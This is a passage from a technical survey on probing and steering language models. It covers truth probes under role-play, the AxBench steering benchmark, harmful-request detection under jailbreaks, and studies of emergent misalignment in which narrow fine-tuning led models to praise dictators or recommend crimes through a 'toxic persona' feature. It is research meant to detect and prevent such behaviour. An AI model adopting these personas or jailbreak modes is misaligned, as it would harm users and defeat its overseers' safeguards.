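Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with probes trained on the statements from *The Geometry of Truth*. They used historical figures such as Darwin as characters because it is known what these figures should believe. They compared falsehoods of the character's own time, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, with other falsehoods on the same topic that the character would have rejected. After ordinary fine-tuning on the persona, the model asserted the period beliefs,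 but their truth scores barely rose, and when challenged, the model defended them hardly more often than the original model did. The period beliefs still scored somewhat higher than the other falsehoods. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, a broad turn toward harmful behavior after training on narrow bad data, raised the truth scores of false claims much more. A truth probe's scores can therefore stay close to the facts while the model asserts something false, but this depends on how the model came to assert it.

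A probe's accuracy may also depend on the persona the model had when the probe was trained. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness under different personas and found that a trait's direction changed with the persona. A probe trained on the default assistant may therefore lose accuracy as the model moves away from that role.

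In November, Ghosh (2026) added the missing intervention in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models endorsed 41 to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% without it, and the truth probes shifted toward "true" on these statements. The detection results alone could suggest that the persona changes what the model takes to be true, and that this changes the answer.

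If that were so, ablating the truth directions should remove most of the persona's effect on the answers, but it removed only 0 to 13%. Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. Most of the effect must therefore come through something other than these truth directions.

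This result is compatible with the interventions in *The Geometry of Truth*, because pushing activations along a direction can change a model's output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Ablation had only a small effect, but the models may still use truth when they answer in character, because they could have a second representation of it that linear probes miss. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism.

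## Five hundred concepts on one benchmark: labeled directions against dictionary features

The truth experiments compared a few methods on one target and did not include sparse autoencoders. In early 2025, Wu and colleagues tested a dozen methods on their benchmark, AxBench, using 500 concepts at a time and the same data and scoring for every method. Simple labeled methods did better than dictionary features, and several later papers dispute that result or try to explain it.

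### The benchmark

The concepts are descriptions of dictionary features. The features come from Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma models. The website Neuronpedia gives a short description of each feature, which a language model wrote after reading texts that strongly activate the feature. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, both instruction-tuned. This choice should favor dictionary features, since every concept has a feature that supposedly represents it.

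Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions in a way that included the concept. The negative examples are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions. The test set, about 72 examples per concept, adds hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be about a savings bank.

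In the steering test, the Gemma model answers everyday requests while the researchers steer it toward the concept. A second language model acts as judge and rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it contains the concept (c), whether it relates to the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing, however good it is otherwise. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

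The benchmark included two versions of the dictionary-feature method. One used the feature whose description had supplied the concept, and the other used the feature with the highest AUROC on the training examples. Linear artificial tomography paired token activations at random, without the template or contrasting instructions that Zou and colleagues had used.

Wu and colleagues also introduced rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which trains one direction w for both detecting and steering a concept. During training, it scores each token by max(0, h·w), where h is the token's activation, then averages the k highest scores and adds w times that average to every activation. It adjusts w to make the positive answers more probable under this edit, while penalizing the scores of tokens outside the top k. Unlike the difference of means and the probe, which depend only on the recorded activations,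 w also depends on how later layers process the edited activations.

In the table, detection is the AUROC averaged over the four places, and steering scores range from 0 to 2. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices. The bag-of-words classifier uses only word counts, not activations.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B layer 10 | Steering, 2B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 | Steering, average |
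|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by labels | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
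| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – | – | – | – | – |

The linear probe ties with the difference of means and ReFT-r1 in detection but comes last in steering among the methods in the table. In *The Geometry of Truth*, part of the probe's disadvantage may have come from its shorter vector. That explanation is less convincing here because Wu and colleagues scaled these directions to length one and tuned the steering strength for every concept.

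Dictionary features fell behind mainly in detection. In steering, the difference of means beat them on 58.7% of concepts on average, but on only 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model. ReFT-r1 beat them on 81.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, no method that edits activations along a single direction worked nearly as well as asking for the concept in the prompt.

PCA and linear artificial tomography did about as badly as you would expect from the worked example with the topic axis. Their results got much worse when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, which left only about 1% of the texts positive, but the ranking of the methods stayed roughly the same.

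### Why the features lagged

Wu and colleagues partly blame the feature descriptions. Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract patterns, and when a description is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent. Choosing features by their AUROC on labeled examples largely fixed this problem for detection, raising the average from 0.695 to 0.917, but it did not improve steering.

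The likely reason is that a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat a sparse autoencoder as a set of probes whose labels are not yet known. As in any probe, some of the encoder's weights are then there to cancel noise, like the negative weight on the second axis in the worked example. The decoder column, which AxBench used for steering, is a better candidate because it is trained to reconstruct activations. But a feature's AUROC depends on its encoder, and so does its automatic description, which is based on the texts that activate the feature. Choosing a feature by either one therefore tells a researcher little about what adding its decoder column will do.

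Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured that effect directly. They first multiplied a feature's decoder column by the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into next-token scores, and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives a rough guess at the words the feature promotes. They then defined two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," strongly amplified the feature, and looked up the best-placed token from the list. If that token has rank r among the |V| tokens of the vocabulary and probability p, the score is the increase in

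(1 − r/|V|) p

over the unedited model. On a neutral prompt the starting value is close to zero, so one run of the model per feature is enough, and no labeled examples are necessary.

In Gemma-2, early-layer features tend to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while late-layer features tend to have the reverse. Few features score high on both. One early feature is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it further made the model write "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A late feature for "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

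Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. These features had an average steering score of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for dictionary features in the original AxBench results. That would put the filtered features above ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and at 87% of its score at layer 20.

These numbers overstate the benefit of the filter. In their own rerun without the filter, features scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each of the three ratings over the test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each answer. Averaging first never gives a lower score. For example, two answers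 rated (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) score 0 in AxBench, but averaging the ratings first gives 1.2.

The comparison is also uneven because the filtered averages include only the concepts whose feature passed, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and the difference of means include all 500. A user who wants to steer toward a particular concept can't skip it just because its feature is weak. Still, the output score helps identify which features work, since removing random features didn't help in Arad and colleagues' own steering tests.

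### Better labels instead of better filters

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the descriptions and came to a somewhat different conclusion. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For every feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active, and predicted a tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They dropped tags with few posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 feature-tag pairs with the best agreement, measured by a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common the tag is. They tuned the strength separately for each pair.

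On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but less well than prompting. A random sample of Neuronpedia's features and descriptions scored about as low in this setup as in AxBench, so the improvement doesn't come from an easier test. Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. Features chosen this way also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so the procedure must be selecting better features as well as better descriptions.

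The output score may matter most when the labels are poor. A feature that closely follows a popular topic over hundreds of posts is probably good, so checking its effect as well adds little. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts their dictionary matched best, and those concepts were easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Their result shows that some dictionary features steer well. AxBench's lower numbers remain the better guide to how well a dictionary feature will steer for a concept chosen in advance.

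They also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some answers that matched the label, which suggests that small differences between methods on this benchmark deserve little trust.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds evidence for this. Across several tasks, it found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach, and that features whose directions lie close to a probe's direction steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. This makes sense if the autoencoder has split one concept across several features.

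The strength of an intervention can matter as much as the choice of feature. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.754 logits (units of the model's raw next-token scores) between interventions based on different codes. When the researchers matched the strengths, the gap was about 0.03 logits on the 477 of 504 inputs where matching succeeded.

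### The mean difference as the best steering vector

Wu and colleagues found that the difference of means steers better than a probe, PCA or a typical dictionary feature, but they didn't say why it should. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offer a theorem. Suppose the data consist of contrast pairs with activations h₊ and h₋, and steering adds a fixed vector v to the negative member. They measure success by the average squared distance to the positive member,

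L(v) = E |h₊ − h₋ − v|²

and prove that the mean of the differences minimizes it. The proof is short. Write d for h₊ − h₋ and m for the average of d. Then

L(v) = E |d − m|² + |m − v|²

The first term doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero exactly when v = m.

Im and Li's theorem assumes little about the data. It requires only that the averages exist, although the variances must also be finite for L to be finite. The same decomposition works for distance defined by any inner product.

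The result therefore depends entirely on the objective, which counts a negative example as successfully steered when its activation is near that of its positive partner. In practice, the text the model writes matters more than this distance, and a small error in one direction can change that text more than a large error in another. The objective also leaves out activations that are already positive, which steering usually shifts too. If a classifier direction that takes little compute to find changes the model's answers more reliably than m does, the theorem is still true, but its objective is the wrong one for steering.

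Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviors in Llama-7B-Chat, all at layer 13. The behaviors include corrigibility (accepting correction) and one-boxing (a choice in a decision theory puzzle). The multiple-choice columns give the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the behavior. The free-text columns give the change in GPT-4's 1-to-10 rating from subtracting the vector to adding it.

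| Behavior | Mean difference, multiple choice | PCA of differences, multiple choice | Probe, multiple choice | Mean difference, free text | Probe, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 41.7 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 79.5 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 79.2 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
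| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 43.1 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 55.8 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The mean difference performs best on all seven behaviors in multiple choice, but the probe performs best on three of them in free text, by a wide margin for corrigibility. Free text is closer to how people use these models, so the ranking is less settled than one might conclude from the theorem.

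The comparison also slightly disadvantages the alternatives. Im and Li define their PCA baseline on differences that all run from negative to positive, without the sign reversals that Zou and colleagues used to preserve the shift, so the table is only weak evidence about the original version. The probe's vector had a length of one standard deviation along its direction, much shorter than the mean difference, and Im and Li capped multipliers at 3.

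On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the right answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 44 percentage points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. The probe's shorter vector raised it by 11 and 7 points, respectively. The mean difference still had the best overall average because it helped so much on the questions the model had got wrong. This suggests steering only when a detector finds that the behavior is missing.

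Results also vary a lot by task. Xie steered Gemma-2-9B to follow formatting instructions that the prompt left out. The mean difference produced valid JSON 97.6% of the time, more than twice as often as the best single dictionary feature. For writing in capitals, a feature described as rules in user agreements did better than the mean difference, with 81.6% against 65.5%. On school mathematics with the untuned models, a feature usually beat the mean difference. But the mean difference mostly worked by making the model begin with "If" or "First", and the features did about as well as adding a word such as "Since" to the prompt. On one set of problems, Gemma-2-2B got 18.9% right with the feature and 18.4% with the word.

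### A test on harmful requests

AxBench's concepts are mostly topics and words. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on a task closer to a safety problem, detecting harmful requests from users. They labeled requests as harmful even when a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) had worked. The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests with several jailbreaks and with harmless edits, such as asking how many words a harmful text contains. A separate test set used different sources, jailbreaks and edits.

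On this second set, an ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.999, better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoders had been expected to do well here, because a probe with thousands of weights can pick up many accidental patterns, while a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have less room for them. Single features couldn't even fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fitted it well but did noticeably worse on the new data. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

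Poor selection can't be the whole explanation. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of each activation, its AUROC on the new data was still about 0.05 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations. The dictionary was therefore missing some of the relevant information. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues consider both explanations and guess that there are several causes.

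Dictionary features did help Smith's team find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks separated the two classes suspiciously well, which revealed that only the harmless data contained questions. The team cleaned the data before training any of the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to some of the linear probe's success. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) were able to get similar insights from simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. After these results, Smith's team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept using them to explore data and unexplained model behavior.

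### Combining dictionaries with mean differences

Several methods use labels and a dictionary together. One of them, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025 and *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline, gives each feature the score

sᵢ = |aᵢ − bᵢ| / (Vᵢ + Wᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the feature's average activations on the two groups of examples, and Vᵢ and Wᵢ are its variances. It then multiplies the selected features by a constant, rebuilds the activations, and takes a difference of means of the result. The score resembles the Fisher discriminant applied to one feature at a time, with the odd property that it depends on units: halving all of a feature's activations doubles its score.

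*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) finds directions without a dictionary. It starts from mean differences in attention head outputs, then refines them to make the positive examples more probable, much as ReFT-r1 does.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use a sparse autoencoder to decompose a mean difference. They match each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtract the two. They then train an autoencoder with only 16 entries on these differences. Its decoder has no constant term, so each difference becomes a sum of a few decoder columns with positive weights. To name a column, they steer with it and have a language model describe how the answers changed. Because this description is based on the column's effect, it avoids the main weakness of Neuronpedia's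 descriptions.

They tested this on medical text compared with general text, and on unsafe answers compared with safe ones, in two models at two layers each. They steered 128 answers with each vector, had a language model name the concept each answer had gained, and measured how similar the names were. The columns that passed a filter produced more consistent names than the mean difference in seven of eight settings. On the unsafe data at the earlier layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity was 0.55 for these columns and 0.19 for the mean difference. In the eighth setting, the mean difference already represented a single narrow topic, cyberattacks.

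Part of the gain comes from the filter, since applying it to randomly chosen individual differences helped too. Consistency is also a different goal from AxBench's, because a vector can have the same effect every time and still produce poor text. But the results support the suspicion that a mean difference combines several things. The mean difference for unsafe answers even contained a part that corresponds to declining the request.

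### From topics to behaviors

The bag-of-words classifier is a reason for caution in applying these results to a behavior such as deception. It reached an AUROC of 0.914 by counting words, only 0.028 less than the best method that used activations. Most AxBench concepts are visible in the text, but a lie often isn't. The training data also have a confounder that a word count can exploit. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negatives, so a difference of means on these data partly reflects which model wrote the text. The detection test penalizes reliance on authorship because GPT-4o-mini also wrote its hard negatives, but the training data contain no such examples.

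Labeled probes' advantage over dictionary features in detection seems to extend beyond AxBench, given the results on harmful intent. It is less clear that the difference of means is better for steering behaviors, because Im and Li's free-text results are split. Steering can also have side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several general benchmarks, even on safe inputs. AxBench would mostly miss such damage, because its judge checks only that an answer is fluent and on topic. Its steering test also only adds concepts, so it can't show whether removing a direction would stop a model from doing something it does on its own.

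A perfect score on a concept called "deception" would still be hard to interpret. The feature might be active on stories about liars, and steering with it might make the model talk about lying. The judge would count that as a success even though the model hadn't deceived anyone.

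## Emergent misalignment: dictionary features and contrastive directions for the same behavior

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can make a language model broadly harmful, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers framed the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intent matters more than the code. Training on bad medical, legal or financial advice can also cause emergent misalignment.

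Emergent misalignment is a better test of the methods than AxBench's topics because it is a behavior and because researchers have versions of the same model with and without it. Some researchers have used a sparse autoencoder to compare the two versions feature by feature. Others have looked for a direction in the original model by contrasting two personas.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used pre-training text to train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, the version before chat training. They expected the important concepts to form during pre-training, so they kept this dictionary of features fixed and applied it to the chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

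They ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. For every feature, they averaged its activation over all tokens and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increases.

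Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 decoder columns, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and had a GPT-4o grader score the answers. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They then selected the ten features with the strongest effects.

Wang and colleagues number the features by how much their activation increased. Feature #10, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, has the strongest effect. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks that have the model play a character without rules, and its peak activation separates these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding its decoder column to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a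 comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

None of the features that had increased more than #10 made the final list, but #573 did. How much a feature changed therefore only roughly predicted the size of its effect.

Most of the other features in the top ten involve sarcasm or fiction, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. The features cause different kinds of misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model had the same mix of misbehavior as any single feature, so no single one of these directions is likely to account for everything fine-tuning does.

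Fine-tuning may activate such features because activating a persona the model already has is an easy way to make bad advice more probable. Doing so also brings out the persona's other habits. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona, its loss fell on all the training datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all those of correct advice. A lower loss means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. Such a persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that OpenAI had trained to give bad advice.

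The increase in the same feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. The activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But the feature stayed fairly inactive in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of those models gave harmful answers, which were often close to incoherent. Wang and colleagues think this behavior is probably a different phenomenon. If so, the feature detects one cause of bad behavior and can miss others.

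### Where the supervision enters

The dictionary was trained without labels, but the search for the ten features used knowledge of the answer. Choosing one feature out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits of information. Ranking the features by activation change supplied about 11 of those bits by narrowing the list to 1,000, and steering supplied the other 10.

The ranking requires prompts that reveal misalignment and a model already known to be misaligned, which amounts to labeling a whole model instead of each example. The steering filter is more directly supervised, because it keeps only the features that raise the grader's score. The grader uses a written rubric to score how evil an answer is, so the features that pass control misalignment as OpenAI defined it. Their effects may be slightly overstated, because OpenAI used the same 44 prompts to rank the features, filter them and measure their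 main effects.

To see how much the ranking depended on these prompts, Wang and colleagues repeated it using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so a researcher without a test for misalignment could have found all four by reading the descriptions of the top 100 features. But two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, and the team say they don't know how to do the steering step without a known target.

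Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reduced the supervision in the selection step. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models, with a separate decoder column for each model. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because small, rare changes add little to the rebuilding error. Kassem and colleagues reserved most of the features for differences between the models and added a penalty for predicting those differences badly:

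|Δ − (D₂ − D₁)f|²

Here Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's, D₁ and D₂ are the two decoders, and f contains only the reserved features.

They then compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder columns and examined only the three features that stood out most, without a grader. In models with emergent misalignment, they found one feature for role-play and manipulative persuasion and another for apologies and refusals. Steering with these features changed the models' behavior as expected. Across ten model organisms, the method did better than other dictionary methods and about as well as methods without a dictionary.

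### A random control on open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the OpenAI search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the field itself. For each field, they took the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most. From these, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as features for jailbreaks or manipulation.

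About a fifth of these features caused emergent misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to switch the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

That feature is an outlier. In the three smaller models, the hand-picked features reached an average misalignment rate of only 2 to 5% at their best strengths. Fifty features drawn at random from the same pool of 200, whose activations had also changed a lot, reached 0.2% or less. Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between a feature's rank by activation change and its effect. A large change after fine-tuning is thus weak evidence that a feature controls the behavior. People reading feature descriptions did much of the useful selection, though about four in five features with plausible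 descriptions did not produce the behavior.

The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently remove it when subtracted from the fine-tuned models. Another Gemma 2 feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1%. Adding features that fine-tuning had weakened, such as those for the assistant's normal role, also reduced it. Fine-tuning may therefore misalign a model through a different feature from the one that most easily induces misalignment through steering.

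Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of the features in a million web documents. The documents that activated the features most were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did, so training on a topic that activates a persona feature is evidently not enough to make a model adopt that persona.

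### The same text with two authors

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) finds directions using the released version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without a misaligned model. Both sides of each contrast pair have the same answer text.

The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. It then reads that answer twice, once under a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once under a prompt that describes the writer as carefully cautious. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each case and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one. The tokens are the same in both cases, so their content cancels out, and the difference reflects the descriptions of the writer, along with any effect of the prompts' wording and length.

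Nadaf uses twelve pairs at 24 middle layers to get 288 difference vectors per domain (medicine, finance, sports and code), then keeps each domain's top four singular vectors. This is equivalent to PCA without first subtracting the average, so the vectors keep the shift from cautious to reckless without the sign flips that Zou and colleagues needed.

The four vectors span a subspace, the set of all their combinations. To compare two such subspaces, Nadaf uses

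overlap = |UᵀV|² / k

where the columns of U and V are the k perpendicular unit vectors of each subspace, and |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces with k = 4 in a space of 5,120 dimensions have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces of different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, and no pair was below 0.479.

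This is 657 times the chance level, but random subspaces barely overlap in such a large space, so exceeding chance is weak evidence. A control contrast between writing styles, such as formal and casual, produced even more similar subspaces across domains, with an overlap of 0.801. To test whether the persona subspace was mostly a style subspace, Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each contrast. The persona and style subspaces overlapped by 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. That overlap is still more than 100 times chance. The more convincing comparison is that persona subspaces from different domains overlap 2.8 times as much with each other as persona does with style.

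This may not exclude every kind of style. Nadaf's contrasts included formal versus casual and terse versus florid writing, whereas many of the features in GPT-4o involve sarcasm, which is partly a style and partly a character.

### Adding and removing the persona

Nadaf then tested the subspace causally, using versions of it from layers 18, 24 and 30. All of them existed before the fine-tuning runs in the tests. Ablation removed up to four directions at each layer, while steering added only the leading one.

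| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention | With a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Projection of the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% | – |
| Ablation after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Steering the original model | 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first row, Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activations at every step of training on risky financial advice. Nadaf stopped the ablation before the test, so the zero reflects what the weights had learned. After a second pass through the training data, the rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without ablation.

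The misalignment rate stayed at zero when Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to a known direction for the assistant persona before ablating it, and the model's answers were more coherent than after ordinary fine-tuning. These results suggest that the ablation did not simply damage the model's ability to act as an assistant, although the original subspace overlaps with the persona direction, with an average cosine of 0.565.

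The random control is weaker than it looks in the table. It removes the same number of dimensions, but a random subspace contains very little of a typical activation, while the persona subspace contains much more. A fairer control, which Nadaf didn't run, would remove an unrelated subspace that contains as much of a typical activation as the persona subspace does. Nadaf also tested only one random subspace, despite repeating the fine-tuning with three seeds.

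A larger problem is that the model didn't learn the narrow behavior either. The share of in-character answers to financial questions fell from 90.2% to 0.0%. The model was trained to give reckless advice, and the ablation may have stopped it from learning to play any reckless character. A benign fine-tuning run kept its intended behavior under the same ablation, but this doesn't rule that out, because the score for keeping the behavior came from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Any intervention that made all answers more aligned would have appeared to preserve the benign behavior and remove the reckless one.

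The steering test avoids this problem because it involves no training. As Nadaf increased the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 times the typical activation length, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At a strength of 0.5, fewer than 5% were coherent, so the usable range is narrow. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment in that range.

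Projecting the subspace out of the weight gradients had almost no effect. Training uses gradients to update the weights, so this projection stopped the trained matrices from changing their output along the persona directions. The model still learned the bad financial advice and became misaligned. A likely explanation is that a layer can change its output along other directions, which later layers, with their original weights, turn into persona activity. Controlling a direction in the activations is therefore different from controlling the weight changes that lead to it.

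Ablation after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf writes that the trained model may also use other routes, or that removing the subspace at this stage may be a weaker intervention. Either way, a direction can be almost indispensable while a model is learning a behavior but less important afterward.

These results all come from one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which did not show every known property of emergent misalignment. When Nadaf fine-tuned it on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same code in an educational framing produced 4.5 to 8.0%, whereas Betley and colleagues had found less misalignment with the educational framing. The experiments also cannot show whether the persona subspace comes from pre-training or from later chat training, because Nadaf extracted it after both.

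### Blocking features during training

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent the broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow task. This is hard because the narrow task is to give bad advice.

They began much as Wang and colleagues had, by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. A feature had to cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one when steered the opposite way. They kept 20 such features. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a feature that the harmful training strengthens, the penalty is

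λ max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same token, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes more active than it was originally. For features that the harmful training weakens, the sign of the difference is reversed.

Penalizing the 20 features from the financial data also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% over six domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4% in relative terms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on prompts they hadn't used to choose the features, so these figures don't have the selection problem of the original search. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only because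 their activation had changed, worked less well or not at all.

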